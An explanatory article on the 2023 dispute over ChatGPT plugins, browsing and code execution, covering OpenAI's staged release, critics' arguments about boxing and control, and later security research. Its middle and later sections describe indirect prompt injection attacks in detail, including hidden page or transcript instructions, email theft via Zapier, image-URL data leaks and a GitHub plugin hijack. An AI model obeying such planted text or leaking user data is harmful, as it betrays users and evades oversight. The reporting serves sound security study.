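# The March 2023 dispute over ChatGPT plugins, web browsing and code execution

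## What OpenAI released in March 2023 and how it worked

ChatGPT plugins let OpenAI's chatbot read web pages, run program code and call outside services during a conversation. OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023, nine days after it gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access to GPT-4, then its newest language model. Critics, among them the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought this gave an immature and poorly understood technology access to the world too soon. OpenAI presented the release as iterative deployment, its policy of releasing systems in steps to a widening group and correcting them along the way. OpenAI also warned of "significant new risks" in its launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), and Mowshowitz granted in *GPT-4 Plugs In* (2023) that developers could already build much the same thing themselves.

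In its current developer documentation, *Plugins*, OpenAI uses the word "plugins" for a later and different way of connecting services to ChatGPT. The plugins in dispute are those of 2023 and 2024.

### One call from start to finish

A language model is a system trained to continue text. It can write an email to book a restaurant table, but it cannot send the email on its own. OpenAI said that the only thing a model can do unaided is "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions the text contains. ChatGPT's training data also stopped in September 2021, so it could not answer questions about later events. Tool use gets around both limits by having the model write a request in a form that other software recognises. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text.

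OpenAI's launch post used a to-do list manager as its example plugin. The developer writes two files. One is the manifest, which is about a dozen lines long and gives the plugin one name and description for users ("TODO Manager", "Manages your TODOs!") and another for the model ("todo_manager", "An app for managing a user's TODOs"). It also gives a logo, a contact address, a legal page and the location of the other file, and specifies whether users must log in, which this example doesn't require.

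That other file describes the plugin's API, the interface through which one program calls another. It lists each address where the service accepts requests, along with what a request there does, what data it needs and what it returns. A to-do list plugin might have an address such as /todos.

When a user switches the plugin on, ChatGPT's software copies the plugin's description and its list of addresses into the model's context, the text that the model continues. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, quotes the documentation as calling the inserted message "invisible to end users".

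Suppose the user now asks what is left on her list. The model generates a request to /todos instead of an answer. Software outside the model sends that request over the internet to the to-do service, which runs its ordinary code on its own server and returns the list. The list is added to the context below the user's question, and the model then generates a sentence telling her that two items remain. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) traced the same sequence in *LLM Platform Security*, a study of 268 plugins from June 2023, and noted that the model may also send details the user never typed into her question, such as her country and state.

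The programmer Simon Willison had a working plugin within a day. In *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023), he connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing databases. He wrote a short description in English and had ChatGPT draft the API file. When he asked for the most popular Datasette plugins, the model wrote a database query for the five with the most stars, received five records and turned them into a readable reply. A couple of times, the model looked up the real answers but then gave invented ones. Willison suspected that ChatGPT was cutting long results short and that the model was making up the missing parts. Whatever the cause, the model received the database's results only as more text to continue from, and nothing forced its final answer to agree with them.

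The loop can also run several times before the user gets an answer. Stephen Wolfram, whose company supplied one of the first plugins, showed ChatGPT querying the plugin about the size of Mercury, getting a result for the wrong Mercury and trying again. In *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023), he also described it writing code, receiving error messages and trying a corrected version. According to Wolfram, ChatGPT had been trained on when to call his plugin, so it did not rely only on the inserted description.

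Before March 2023, OpenAI had already built a web-browsing research model, *WebGPT* (2021), and developers, including Willison, had written short programs that connected language models to tools.

### How a stranger's text can steer the model

Wolfram's company controlled its plugin's behaviour mostly through inserted instructions written in English. These asked ChatGPT to translate foreign-language questions before sending them on and told it, in capitals, never to use a certain style of variable name. ChatGPT usually followed them but sometimes did the wrong thing. Wolfram compared the work to animal wrangling.

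The system was working as designed when sentences from an outside company entered the context and changed what the model did. Text from a web page enters the same way. If a user asks for a summary of a hotel's website, her request and the hotel's text end up in one stream. Software can label the source of each part, but the model has only a trained tendency to respect the labels. If a line on the page tells the assistant to recommend a different site or look up the user's mail, the model may follow it, because it is an instruction in the same language as hers.

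Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this attack indirect prompt injection. In ordinary prompt injection, the person typing to the model tries to make it break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker takes no part in the conversation and instead plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it. The paper compared feeding a model untrusted text to running untrusted code. The researchers tested the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based chatbot, which could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. The chatbot followed instructions on the page that human visitors could not see.

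Greshake and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2023, so the basic weakness was public a month before the launch. They later revised the paper to cover ChatGPT plugins. How much harm the weakness could do depended on what else the model had access to. An injected instruction can make any chatbot mislead its user. If the chatbot can also call other services, the instruction can make it send the user's data to the attacker or take an action in the user's name.

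### The browser, the code interpreter and everyone else's services

OpenAI ran two of the plugins itself, and it limited both quite tightly.

The browser could look things up but could not fill in forms. OpenAI limited it to GET requests, which ask for a page, and excluded POST requests, which submit something, such as an order or a comment. Searches went through Microsoft's Bing, which filtered unreliable and offensive material. The browser ran in a service isolated from the rest of OpenAI's systems, followed site owners' requests to keep automated visitors out, limited its own traffic and showed the user which pages it had visited. The GET rule still left a way to pass information out, because a web address can carry data and an attacker can choose the address that the browser requests. OpenAI claimed only that the rule "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some kinds of risk.

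The code interpreter, by contrast, let the model write and run Python programs, continue its work throughout a conversation, and accept and return files. The programs ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with temporary storage, limited resources and no internet access. A badly written or malicious program could spoil the user's results but do little else as long as the sandbox remained secure. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off the internet made the tool less useful and called that "the right initial tradeoff".

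ChatGPT could take real actions through third-party plugins, which OpenAI described as its "safety-first" method of connecting models to the outside world. The first twelve came from Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. The model could do only what each company's API allowed, so if an API could only search flights, the model could not book them. OpenAI also published code for a retrieval plugin that let ChatGPT search an organisation's own documents.

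In practice some of the actions were modest. TechSpot's *New ChatGPT plugins will allow the bot to access the internet* reported that ChatGPT looked up a recipe and bought its ingredients in a demonstration by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But when Ben Thompson tried the Instacart plugin a few days after the launch for Stratechery's *ChatGPT Gets a Computer*, he got a link to a filled shopping cart and still had to complete the purchase himself. He could load three of the store's eleven plugins at a time.

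Zapier connects other companies' software so that, for example, an incoming email can add a row to a spreadsheet. Its single plugin therefore gave ChatGPT access to more than 5,000 apps, including Gmail. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Zapier's chief technology officer, Bryan Helmig, explained the underlying interface to Tan (2023) in *Building APIs for AI*. Zapier had wrapped each of its more than 20,000 actions as a separate tool for a language model. A caller only had to supply an instruction in plain language, which one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models turned into a specific API call.

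Zapier's plugin could connect ChatGPT to 5,000 apps, but users first had to give explicit permission for each action. They could then set the details of an action themselves or let the model guess them. Zapier later reported that customers were replying to emails directly from ChatGPT.

Strangers write most people's email, just as they write web pages, so an email can contain injected instructions. A single plugin that lets an assistant both read and send email can expose it to those instructions and give it a way to send data out. The restrictions on the browser and the sandbox did not cover this risk. The safeguards were the permissions the user chose, the model's training and OpenAI's rules for developers.

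To prevent unwanted actions, those rules required any plugin making POST requests to ask the user to confirm. But OpenAI required developers to build that step, so its quality depended on each developer. By the summer, Iqbal and colleagues recorded, OpenAI also reviewed plugins before listing them, required encrypted connections, required a login where a plugin acted on a user's behalf, restricted each plugin to its own web domain and said it would remove plugins that changed after review. The three researchers thought the rules were a step in the right direction but insufficient, and they had some evidence, partly anecdotal, that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

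### What the testers found, and who got access

Before the launch, OpenAI staff and outside collaborators red-teamed the system, meaning they tried to make it cause harm. OpenAI reported that they had found ways for plugins, "if released without safeguards", to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information passed to them from users' conversations. The company said it was using the findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly when a plugin was running, and decide how gradually to open access.

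OpenAI's list of attacks was frank for a product announcement but weak as evidence. OpenAI did not say how many attempts were made or whether the same attacks worked with the safeguards in place, so readers could not tell how much of the problem remained. Mowshowitz took the list to mean that the testers had found a great many problems but had been looking for the wrong kind.

On the first day, OpenAI began admitting people from a waiting list, starting with a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It planned to let developers use plugins in their own products, through its API, only after this trial. Brockman described the aim as learning "from contact with reality", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called plugins "very experimental still", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare* reported. A developer could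 share an unreviewed plugin with at most 15 other people, according to Apidog's *The Open API is set as the Standard for ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), and only other developers could install it. Users had to turn on each plugin manually.

The staged release also applied to the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list the browser, the code interpreter and third-party plugins as three separate experimental models, which suggests that a conversation could use only one of them at a time. Wolfram's *Q&A from April 17, 2023* (2023) says that the version of ChatGPT offering the Wolfram plugin ran on the older GPT-3.5, although much of the commentary spoke of GPT-4 getting plugins.

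OpenAI first gave access to a small group. On 12 May, seven weeks after the announcement, it began offering web browsing and third-party plugins to all Plus subscribers as a beta they could turn on in their settings. The code interpreter followed in July.

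## The case against the launch

Mowshowitz liked the product. He began *GPT-4 Plugs In* by saying that GPT-4's ignorance of recent events had made it unsuitable for many practical uses, that he was using Perplexity or Google's Bard for those instead, and that plugins were about to change this. Most of what he then wrote about safety is sarcastic, so readers have to infer his arguments from the jokes.

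### The announcement, line by line

His first complaint concerned access to plugins more than the model. A hacker posting as rez0__ had reported, in a message reproduced in *ChatGPT Plug-ins* (Tsai, 2023), that removing one parameter from a request to OpenAI's servers revealed more than 80 unreleased plugins. They included one for cryptocurrency prices and one called DAN, which is also the name of a popular prompt for bypassing ChatGPT's rules. According to rez0__, people could also use these plugins, because the only permission check ran on the user's own machine, where the user could alter it.

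Nobody quoted in Tsai's post claimed that this had hurt anyone, and it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4 was dangerous. But it matters for the staged release, which works only if OpenAI controls who can use what.

Mowshowitz also criticized developers for writing the model's instructions in plain English and leaving it to work out the rest. He doubted that anyone had tested the results as programmers test code or knew how they would fail. Iqbal and colleagues later made the same complaint more calmly, writing that natural language can be interpreted imprecisely and that plugins cannot be trusted implicitly because arbitrary third parties develop them.

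He then singled out Zapier, which he said connected GPT to all of a user's private information and accounts and let it do whatever it wanted. That was an overstatement, because Zapier had a permission step, but a user who left an action's details to the model was permitting much that she hadn't seen.

OpenAI warned in its own safety section that plugins might take harmful or unintended actions and help people who would "defraud, mislead, or abuse others". Mowshowitz found this obvious. He thought direct internet access combined with the ability to call other software was about the least safe option available, though he understood why a company would want it. He gave OpenAI some credit for the limits on its own tools, which he called "real restrictions that actually matter for functionality", so long as nobody used a different plugin to get around them. He also wondered how long the browser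 would stay unable to submit forms. But he thought that with Microsoft's content filter OpenAI was now censoring material twice, and he worried that this would push people towards open-source models.

The remark about getting around restrictions is the strongest point in this part of the essay. OpenAI assessed its tools one at a time, writing, for instance, that the retrieval plugin had no "external effects". Assessing tools separately doesn't show what happens when one can read private data and another can send a request to a stranger's website. Keeping OpenAI's own browser in a separate mode would have blocked some combinations, but outside developers could supply browsing plugins. Willison (2023) reported in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that in May a security researcher used one of these plugins with Zapier to extract a user's email.

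### Four ways to add risk to something people could already do

Halfway through, Mowshowitz raised the main objection to his own complaint, which was that developers had already been connecting OpenAI's models to other software through the API. Anyone who could program could call GPT from a Python script and run the script in a loop, so if GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, the danger already existed. He asked how much new risk plugins added, and he gave four answers.

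Plugins made connected models easier for ordinary users, who no longer had to know how to code. The connection became close to a default, and users would be more willing to trust it. A reader commenting on the essay argued that people who find the connection in a menu assume a competent person has already thought it through, while someone who has to build it herself has time to wonder why nobody offers it and probably has the skill to take precautions.

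Plugins also made connections easier to build and more worth building, because ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users. Only a few of them could use plugins at first. Mowshowitz expected plugins to lead to far more such systems.

His third answer was that everyone could get into very bad habits. He later described a series of AI products that asked users to share all their information so that the model had context, and often to grant it all their permissions so that it could act for them. He had no idea how anyone could be in a position to trust that.

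The last answer was training, which Mowshowitz missed at first. He had assumed that OpenAI gave an ordinary model a description of each plugin. A reader told him, rudely, that this was misinformation. The reader argued that a model that only reads a description of a tool will repeat the same mistakes with it, whereas OpenAI could train the model on its successes and failures, which no user could do. The descriptions also took up room, and the reader put some of them at more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about an eighth of what GPT-4 could then hold in a conversation. Mowshowitz asked for better manners, read Wolfram's post, found that OpenAI had taught ChatGPT when to call the Wolfram plugin, and corrected his essay.

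After the correction, he thought plugins were "substantially stronger than improvised alternatives", but he still doubted that they were a large fundamental shift from what a patient developer could have achieved with careful instructions. He did call the change huge for users and in practical impact. When he learned that people could use the same plugins with other models, such as Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, he took it as further confirmation that the underlying capabilities had not changed. He expected people to do many useful things and many deeply unwise things with plugins, since plugins made both easier.

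That doubt seems reasonable given the evidence at the time. Wolfram showed in his post that the training happened but not how much it helped, and other early users saw ChatGPT call his plugin badly.

### Losing the box

Other critics cared less about this release than about what it would lead to. Johnson (2023), in *Now that chat GPT is plugged in, things could get weird*, covered the launch for Wired five days after the announcement. In that article, Hendrycks raised concerns about the loss of an air gap, the separation that keeps a sensitive computer off every network. He was also concerned that jailbroken models, which users have tricked out of their safety training, would now be able to act, and that the launch would set a precedent for rivals. The linguist Emily Bender and the data-ethics researcher Ali Alkhatib raised present harms. Their objections didn't depend on forecasts about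 future models, and OpenAI's red team had already identified fraudulent email as one route to such harm.

In April, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* gave a longer version of the argument about future systems. The Center is Hendrycks's organisation, but the wording may not be his own.

The Center began by claiming that language models had been confined to text, so a person had to step in before anything happened, and that plugins removed that person. One well-known proposal for controlling much more advanced AI is to keep it in a "box" and let out only written text. The Center thought plugins directly contradicted this proposal, because future systems would have easy access to the world already in place. This account oversimplifies the history, since programs built on the API could already act on a model's output with nobody watching, and OpenAI's rules did ask plugin developers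 to have users confirm anything that submitted data. The Center's argument about normal practice is stronger. If the leading company routinely connects each model to outside services, keeping a later and more dangerous one in a box means reversing that practice.

The Center also argued that tools would make jailbreaks more dangerous. GPT-4 could supply dangerous information, and the Center's examples were bioweapons, bombs and buying ransomware. People already knew how to get past the model's refusals, and with tools it might carry out the dangerous steps itself. This risk depends on whether an available plugin can do something a criminal wants done. A plugin that sends email is more useful to a criminal than one that books restaurant tables, so the argument works much better for fraud and spam than for weapons.

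The Center also worried about which other models would use the plugin format. GPT-4 had been trained to refuse some requests, but the format was not tied to GPT-4, and the Center asked what would happen when GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, got the same connections. Mowshowitz had also noticed that other models could use the format, but he drew the milder conclusion that capabilities were not changing. He and the Center could both be right. When a retailer writes a description of its service for ChatGPT, any other model that can read the description can use it too, and OpenAI said it hoped for open standards of this kind.

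About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier. The Center for AI Safety thought it likely that OpenAI's decision had put pressure on Anthropic. The timing fits, but Zapier's own plans could also explain it, because Zapier had been building an interface for language models in general and had its own reasons to sign up more than one developer. By June, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* was treating the launch as an example of a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all of them were careful, but none wants to be careful alone. That is a plausible description of the industry, but a single product that followed a week later is weak evidence for it.

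### No way back

The short essay *ChatGPT Plugins - The Beginning of the End* raised a different concern, dependence on language models. It conceded that GPT-4 might not be able to destroy civilisation. But because any developer could now connect ChatGPT to outside software, it predicted that businesses would build language models into everything and let them act on their own. Soon any outage would be economically unacceptable, which would make the change irreversible. Meanwhile the models would keep improving. The essay speculated that the next few versions, plus the right feedback loop through some combination of plugins, could be enough to produce an agent capable of catastrophe.

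The argument is weakest where it moves from an outage to the next model. A business that depends on GPT-4 needs GPT-4 to keep running, but that doesn't mean OpenAI must connect GPT-5 to the same services on the day it is finished. A company could in principle keep the old model running while it tested the new one in isolation. The argument works only if customers also insist on the newest model with all the old connections, or if competitors offer them such a model first. That could well happen, and it would make the Center's worry about rivals part of this argument too, but the essay did not argue for it.

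### What an attacker could already do

The critics had one piece of experimental evidence from before the launch. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *More than you've asked for*, the first version of their paper on indirect prompt injection, built a small chat application to attack, using one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models and LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools. The application could search, look at the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read an address book and send email. All the tools returned prepared material, so nothing reached a real website or inbox.

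The researchers demonstrated six attacks. In one, the user asked about Albert Einstein and the application fetched an encyclopedia page containing a short instruction that an ordinary visitor could not see. The instruction directed the model to a second, longer set of instructions, which it then followed. In another, the compromised model checked the attacker's server for new instructions whenever the user typed something. A third attack was meant to get the user to reveal her name, so that the model could leak it through a search. This attack worked poorly until the researchers changed their approach, because the models were not good at manipulating people and often ignored the planted instructions.

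These demonstrations showed that the attacks were feasible on a toy system with the randomness in the model's output turned off. They do not show how often such attacks would succeed against a real product. The model also lacked ChatGPT's training from human feedback. Greshake and colleagues said it was unclear whether that training would help, since it might also make a model better at following an attacker's instructions. They suspected that the name-stealing attack would be easier against a model trained to use its tools. If so, the training that makes plugins work better could also make them easier to hijack, which is another aspect of Mowshowitz's fourth risk.

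The experiment also supports the other side of the dispute, because the researchers needed no plugins. They built everything from the public API and a free library, and they noted that several companies were already deploying applications made with that library.

### Leike's warning and the marginal-risk reply

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), addressed this question shortly before the plugin announcement. He publicly asked whether everyone could pause and think before scrambling to integrate language models deeply throughout the economy (Willison, 2023). He called the models "quite immature technology" and said "we don't understand how it works". He feared "a lot of correlated failures", which occur when thousands of businesses rely on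 the same model and its faults affect them all at once.

An open letter that month asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This pause would not have affected plugins.

To critics, OpenAI seemed to have ignored its own head of alignment. Leike gave a different account that summer, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A listener asked whether the warning reflected a disagreement inside OpenAI. Leike said that his post had been somewhat ambiguous and that people had read it in lots of ways. Plugins, he said, "don't really add anything fundamentally new that people couldn't already do". He said the colleagues who built them sat next to his team, talked with it, and had thought about sandboxes and about letting models spend money. He had meant the warning for people rushing to try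 GPT-4 on everything. He advised them to keep a fallback, learn the model's limits, and either read any code it wrote or run it in a sandbox.

Leike worked at OpenAI and gave his explanation months later, and he did not say outright whether anyone there had disagreed about timing. Still, his explanation fits what he had written, which mentioned neither plugins nor OpenAI. It also matches, almost word for word, the concession made by Mowshowitz, who had no reason to protect the company.

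The reply is a good answer to claims about what is possible. It refutes the idea that before 23 March language models could act on the world only through a person. AutoGPT, a program that had a language model plan and carry out the steps toward a user's goal, is further evidence. It ran on the API without plugins, and by April it was extremely popular, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, although it planned poorly and repeated its own mistakes.

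The risk also depends on scale. Someone who plants instructions on a web page gains more when more assistants read the page and more of those can open a mailbox. A few hundred programmers with home-made tools are hardly worth the trouble, but millions of subscribers with Gmail attached would be, even though every one of those connections was already technically possible. OpenAI conceded much of this in its launch post, which said that a wider range of applications may raise the risk from "mistaken or misaligned actions". Tools also appeared to matter for the economy. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a working paper that OpenAI had just released, giving chatbots tools raised the estimated share of potentially exposed jobs from 14% to 46%. That figure covers tools of every kind, including ones built on the API, so it doesn't measure what plugins added. Still, if packaging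 tools for a mass audience matters a great deal for the economy, it is hard to argue that it barely affects risk.

The reply also leaves out the difference between developers and ChatGPT subscribers. A developer using the API can follow Leike's own precautions because she chooses which services to connect, writes the instructions, and can read the code and build a fallback. A subscriber who switches on three plugins does none of this. She relies on OpenAI to have been careful for her, since strangers wrote the plugin descriptions and she never sees the text that enters the conversation.

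The reply doesn't settle the argument about dependence either, which is about later models. Leike did address later models when Wiblin suggested that companies now seemed to put every model on the internet as soon as they had made it. He said that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for eight months before releasing it, and that its presence on the API did not mean every future model would be immediately available to everyone for everything. He called the choice a difficult trade-off between giving as many people as possible access to AI and guarding against misuse and misalignment, and he left open how OpenAI would make it.

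## OpenAI's defence, and how it worked out for plugins

In its launch post, OpenAI said it was rolling out plugins gradually so that it could study "their real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". It did not claim to have removed the risks. This defence treats a launch as partly an experiment, in which a slow rollout limits the damage while the company finds out what goes wrong.

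### How the loop works

OpenAI had described the method a year earlier in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Leike co-wrote. Before a release, staff look for risks with tests and red-teaming. The company then gives a small group access, monitors and limits their use, and reviews whatever goes wrong. It makes corrections before giving more people access. The next, stronger model goes through the same steps.

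OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 shows what a company can learn from the method. OpenAI had prepared mostly for political disinformation, and it limited the length of the model's output because it feared long misleading articles. A pilot study then suggested that the limits did little to stop people breaking the rules. OpenAI also caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model, some in ways it had barely planned for, such as spam for dubious medical products. More laboratory testing probably would not have revealed those uses.

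OpenAI made this argument in general terms two weeks after the plugin announcement, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It added that society needs time to adjust, and that running the models on its own service lets it detect and act on misuse. It promised to become more cautious as models improved, and said it might have to wait longer before releasing later systems than it had with GPT-4.

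Brockman had spoken of contact with reality at the launch, and he gave his reason in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted that month. He thought mistaken predictions about the technology could go unnoticed without early and frequent contact. One of his suggestions was to release successive snapshots of a model from a single training run, so that each version would be only slightly better than the last.

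In 2025 OpenAI explained the assumption behind this in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive as a sudden jump. If it does, the only way to learn much from today's weak systems is to practise for that jump by treating them with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially holding back GPT-2, an early language model. But if each system is only somewhat more useful than the last, developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI wrote that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

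For this to work, someone has to notice the failures and report them to a person who can fix them. The failures have to be small enough to undo, and the fixes have to come before access widens, or the small trial will only have postponed the exposure. The lessons from a weak model also have to hold for a stronger one. OpenAI partly conceded that they might not, writing that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

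### The first reports

Outsiders noticed one of the most persistent faults before most subscribers had plugins. SecurityWeek later reported that Roman Samoilenko and Johann Rehberger independently discovered in the spring of 2023 that ChatGPT could leak conversations through images. ChatGPT displayed any image whose web address the model wrote in its answer, and displaying an image requires a request to the server that hosts it. An injected instruction could make the model put parts of the conversation into the address, and whoever ran the server would receive them.

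Rehberger reported this on 9 April and pointed out that plugins would let an attacker exploit it remotely. OpenAI told him the behaviour was a feature and that it had no plans to change it.

The flaw was still there when the wider beta began on 12 May. Three days later Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, recorded the first injection he had seen in the wild against a ChatGPT plugin. Rehberger had added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, and a plugin that summarised videos passed them to the model. A tester writing for EDRM, an organisation for people who handle electronic evidence, repeated the attack on 18 and 19 May. Part of it failed, but after every summary ChatGPT introduced itself as a genie and told the same joke. The tester thought someone had patched the flaw soon afterwards.

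Rehberger next found that the text of a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin when the user had only asked it to open the page. He then looked for a more powerful plugin and chose Zapier's. In the email attack that Willison reported on 19 May, a web page got ChatGPT to read the user's latest email and send a summary of it to Rehberger's server. The user only had to have ChatGPT open the page with Zapier's plugin and a web-browsing plugin switched on. Rehberger explained the attack in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

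Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Rehberger thought the login was important because injected text could otherwise get ChatGPT to follow the confirmation link itself. But the new step protected only Zapier's customers. He wanted OpenAI to stop one plugin from triggering another by default and to show users what data was about to be sent out.

### Rules without much enforcement

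OpenAI mostly answered with rules for developers. It said it would not list plugins that acted without the user's confirmation. Rehberger checked the store again, and in *Plugin Vulnerabilities* he counted 445 approved plugins. Of these, 51 used OAuth, a standard way for one service to act in a person's account at another. He tried a few and found several more that a web page could hijack. This showed that OpenAI was approving plugins that broke its own rule, though not how common the problem was, since he picked which ones to try.

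The worst of them was Chat with Code, which worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page made all of a user's private code public. He wrote that he had contacted OpenAI at least four times over several months and received little or no response.

Then someone posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub entry, apparently by accident, while the Chat with Code plugin was on. The post reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI removed the plugin for failing to ask for confirmation. Rehberger welcomed the removal in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* but noted that other plugins were still vulnerable. In September he wrote in *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* that OpenAI was still enforcing the rule inconsistently and had marked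 the image leak as something it would not fix.

Most of this is one man's account of his own correspondence. He was fair to the company, calling himself a happy ChatGPT user and accepting that plugins were still in beta. But if he is right about the dates, OpenAI had an early report of the image leak and kept widening access anyway.

OpenAI acted much faster on a different fault. On 22 June it brought browsing to its mobile app. On 3 July, according to its release notes, it switched browsing off because the tool could show content "in ways we don't want", for example by giving users the full text of a web page when they asked for it. Browsing returned twelve weeks later, on 27 September, and left beta on 17 October. OpenAI could therefore withdraw a tool from every subscriber. It did so over a fault that mainly affected website owners, but left plugins running throughout the email and GitHub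 demonstrations.

### What three researchers found in the store

While Rehberger looked for the most damaging attack he could build, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner tried to catalogue everything that could go wrong, in a study of 268 plugins. They began with attacks known from phones, websites and smart-home devices, and asked what a plugin, a user and OpenAI's platform could each do to the others. They then read every plugin's manifest and API file by hand. When a plugin looked capable of an attack on their list, they installed it in ChatGPT and tested it, revising the list as they went. The testing ran from 6 June to 31 July 2023.

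Iqbal and colleagues identified 27 plugins with features that could help someone take over a user's account, 35 that could gather too much data about users and 37 that could manipulate them. The researchers said these risky capabilities might result from bugs or poor design. They did not mount attacks or show that any developer meant harm.

Some of the examples are still alarming. Two server-management plugins worked by accessing the user's machine, and one asked for the user's password or private key. Another plugin, which exported conversations as PDFs, sent its developer the whole chat, including the researchers' test credentials.

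Other examples are closer to pushy marketing. Expedia wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should "ALWAYS" use the plugin for travel questions. When the researchers installed it alongside two competitors, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction to reply in English. ChatGPT then answered an Urdu question in English, although nobody had used the plugin in that conversation.

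The AMZPRO case, like the email theft, exposed a design choice: all the active plugins shared one conversation. A careful developer could protect her own plugin but could not change that design. The researchers recommended isolating each plugin and defining how plugins pass information to one another, as web browsers do with websites.

The researchers told OpenAI before they published. The company thanked them and said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That may have been true in a narrow sense, since nobody had broken into OpenAI's own systems, but the researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk too. At least one plugin developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and according to the researchers, OpenAI had not fixed it.

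### Few users, then a successor

Hardly anyone seems to have needed third-party plugins. In June 2023 Willison noted that Altman had said they lacked product-market fit, meaning that they had not found real demand. Altman's remark came from an interview that was taken down at OpenAI's request, according to Gizmodo. Willison himself used browsing and the code interpreter every day, but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. He liked another writer's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and that people who don't will find a chat hard to steer.

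Few people used plugins, so the trial was a poor test of how safe popular plugins would be. Rehberger and the Washington researchers reported no thefts by criminals, but criminals had little to gain from attacking a feature with so few users.

On 6 November OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone with a paid account could build from instructions, files and tools. The same day, it took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. OpenAI's release notes have no entry for the closure.

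OpenAI attributed the decision to the popularity of GPTs with users and builders, and did not mention security. By OpenAI's count, the plugin store had a little over 1,000 plugins, while the GPT Store already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. A GPT doesn't have to call an outside service, so the number of GPTs doesn't measure risk. But those that did call one used "actions", which Iqbal and colleagues describe as similar in structure to plugins.

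The image leak also worked in GPTs. Rehberger built a GPT that offered to play tic-tac-toe, asked the player for personal details and sent them to his server, as he showed in *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*. OpenAI first acted on the leak in December 2023, more than eight months after his report. By then it had opened plugins to all Plus subscribers, launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies and released GPTs.

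The repair was partial. ChatGPT's web version now checked with OpenAI's servers that an image address was safe before loading it, but Rehberger found in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that small amounts of text could still leak slowly, and that the iPhone app had no such check. Willison thought it a bit weird that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside sites. In December 2024 the security company Tenable told OpenAI about a way around the check, which OpenAI had still not fixed when Tenable (2025) published its findings. In September 2025 another security firm, Radware, reported an attack that leaked data one character at a time, much like the slow leak Rehberger had found two years earlier. OpenAI patched it that December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

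OpenAI did learn something, though slowly and always after a wider release. An attacker could once take a summary of a whole conversation in a single request, but later had to extract text one letter at a time.

Some of what Rehberger asked for in 2023 now exists. *Plugins in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide to its current system, describes approval requirements for actions and limits on what each connected account can reach, with settings in ChatGPT itself. It does not say whether the old plugins led to these controls. OpenAI is now phasing out custom GPTs as well. Some business customers have been unable to create new ones since 26 October 2026, and OpenAI offers ways to convert an old GPT into a plugin.

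### Knowing when to stop

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to the 2025 statement, Mowshowitz praised the document and agreed with iterative deployment "at the current margins", given proper precautions. He supported it only if a company used its releases partly to work out when to stop making them.

Mowshowitz disagreed with OpenAI mainly about how suddenly models would change. OpenAI expected fairly smooth progress, whereas he thought several past models had abruptly opened up new kinds of use. He expected the important sudden changes to come later, when safety methods might stop working just as models became capable enough for a failure to be dangerous. The two could easily coincide, because greater capability might be what makes the methods fail. A developer would then lose the ability to notice failures and to undo them at about the same time, without warning,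 after years of good results with weaker models.

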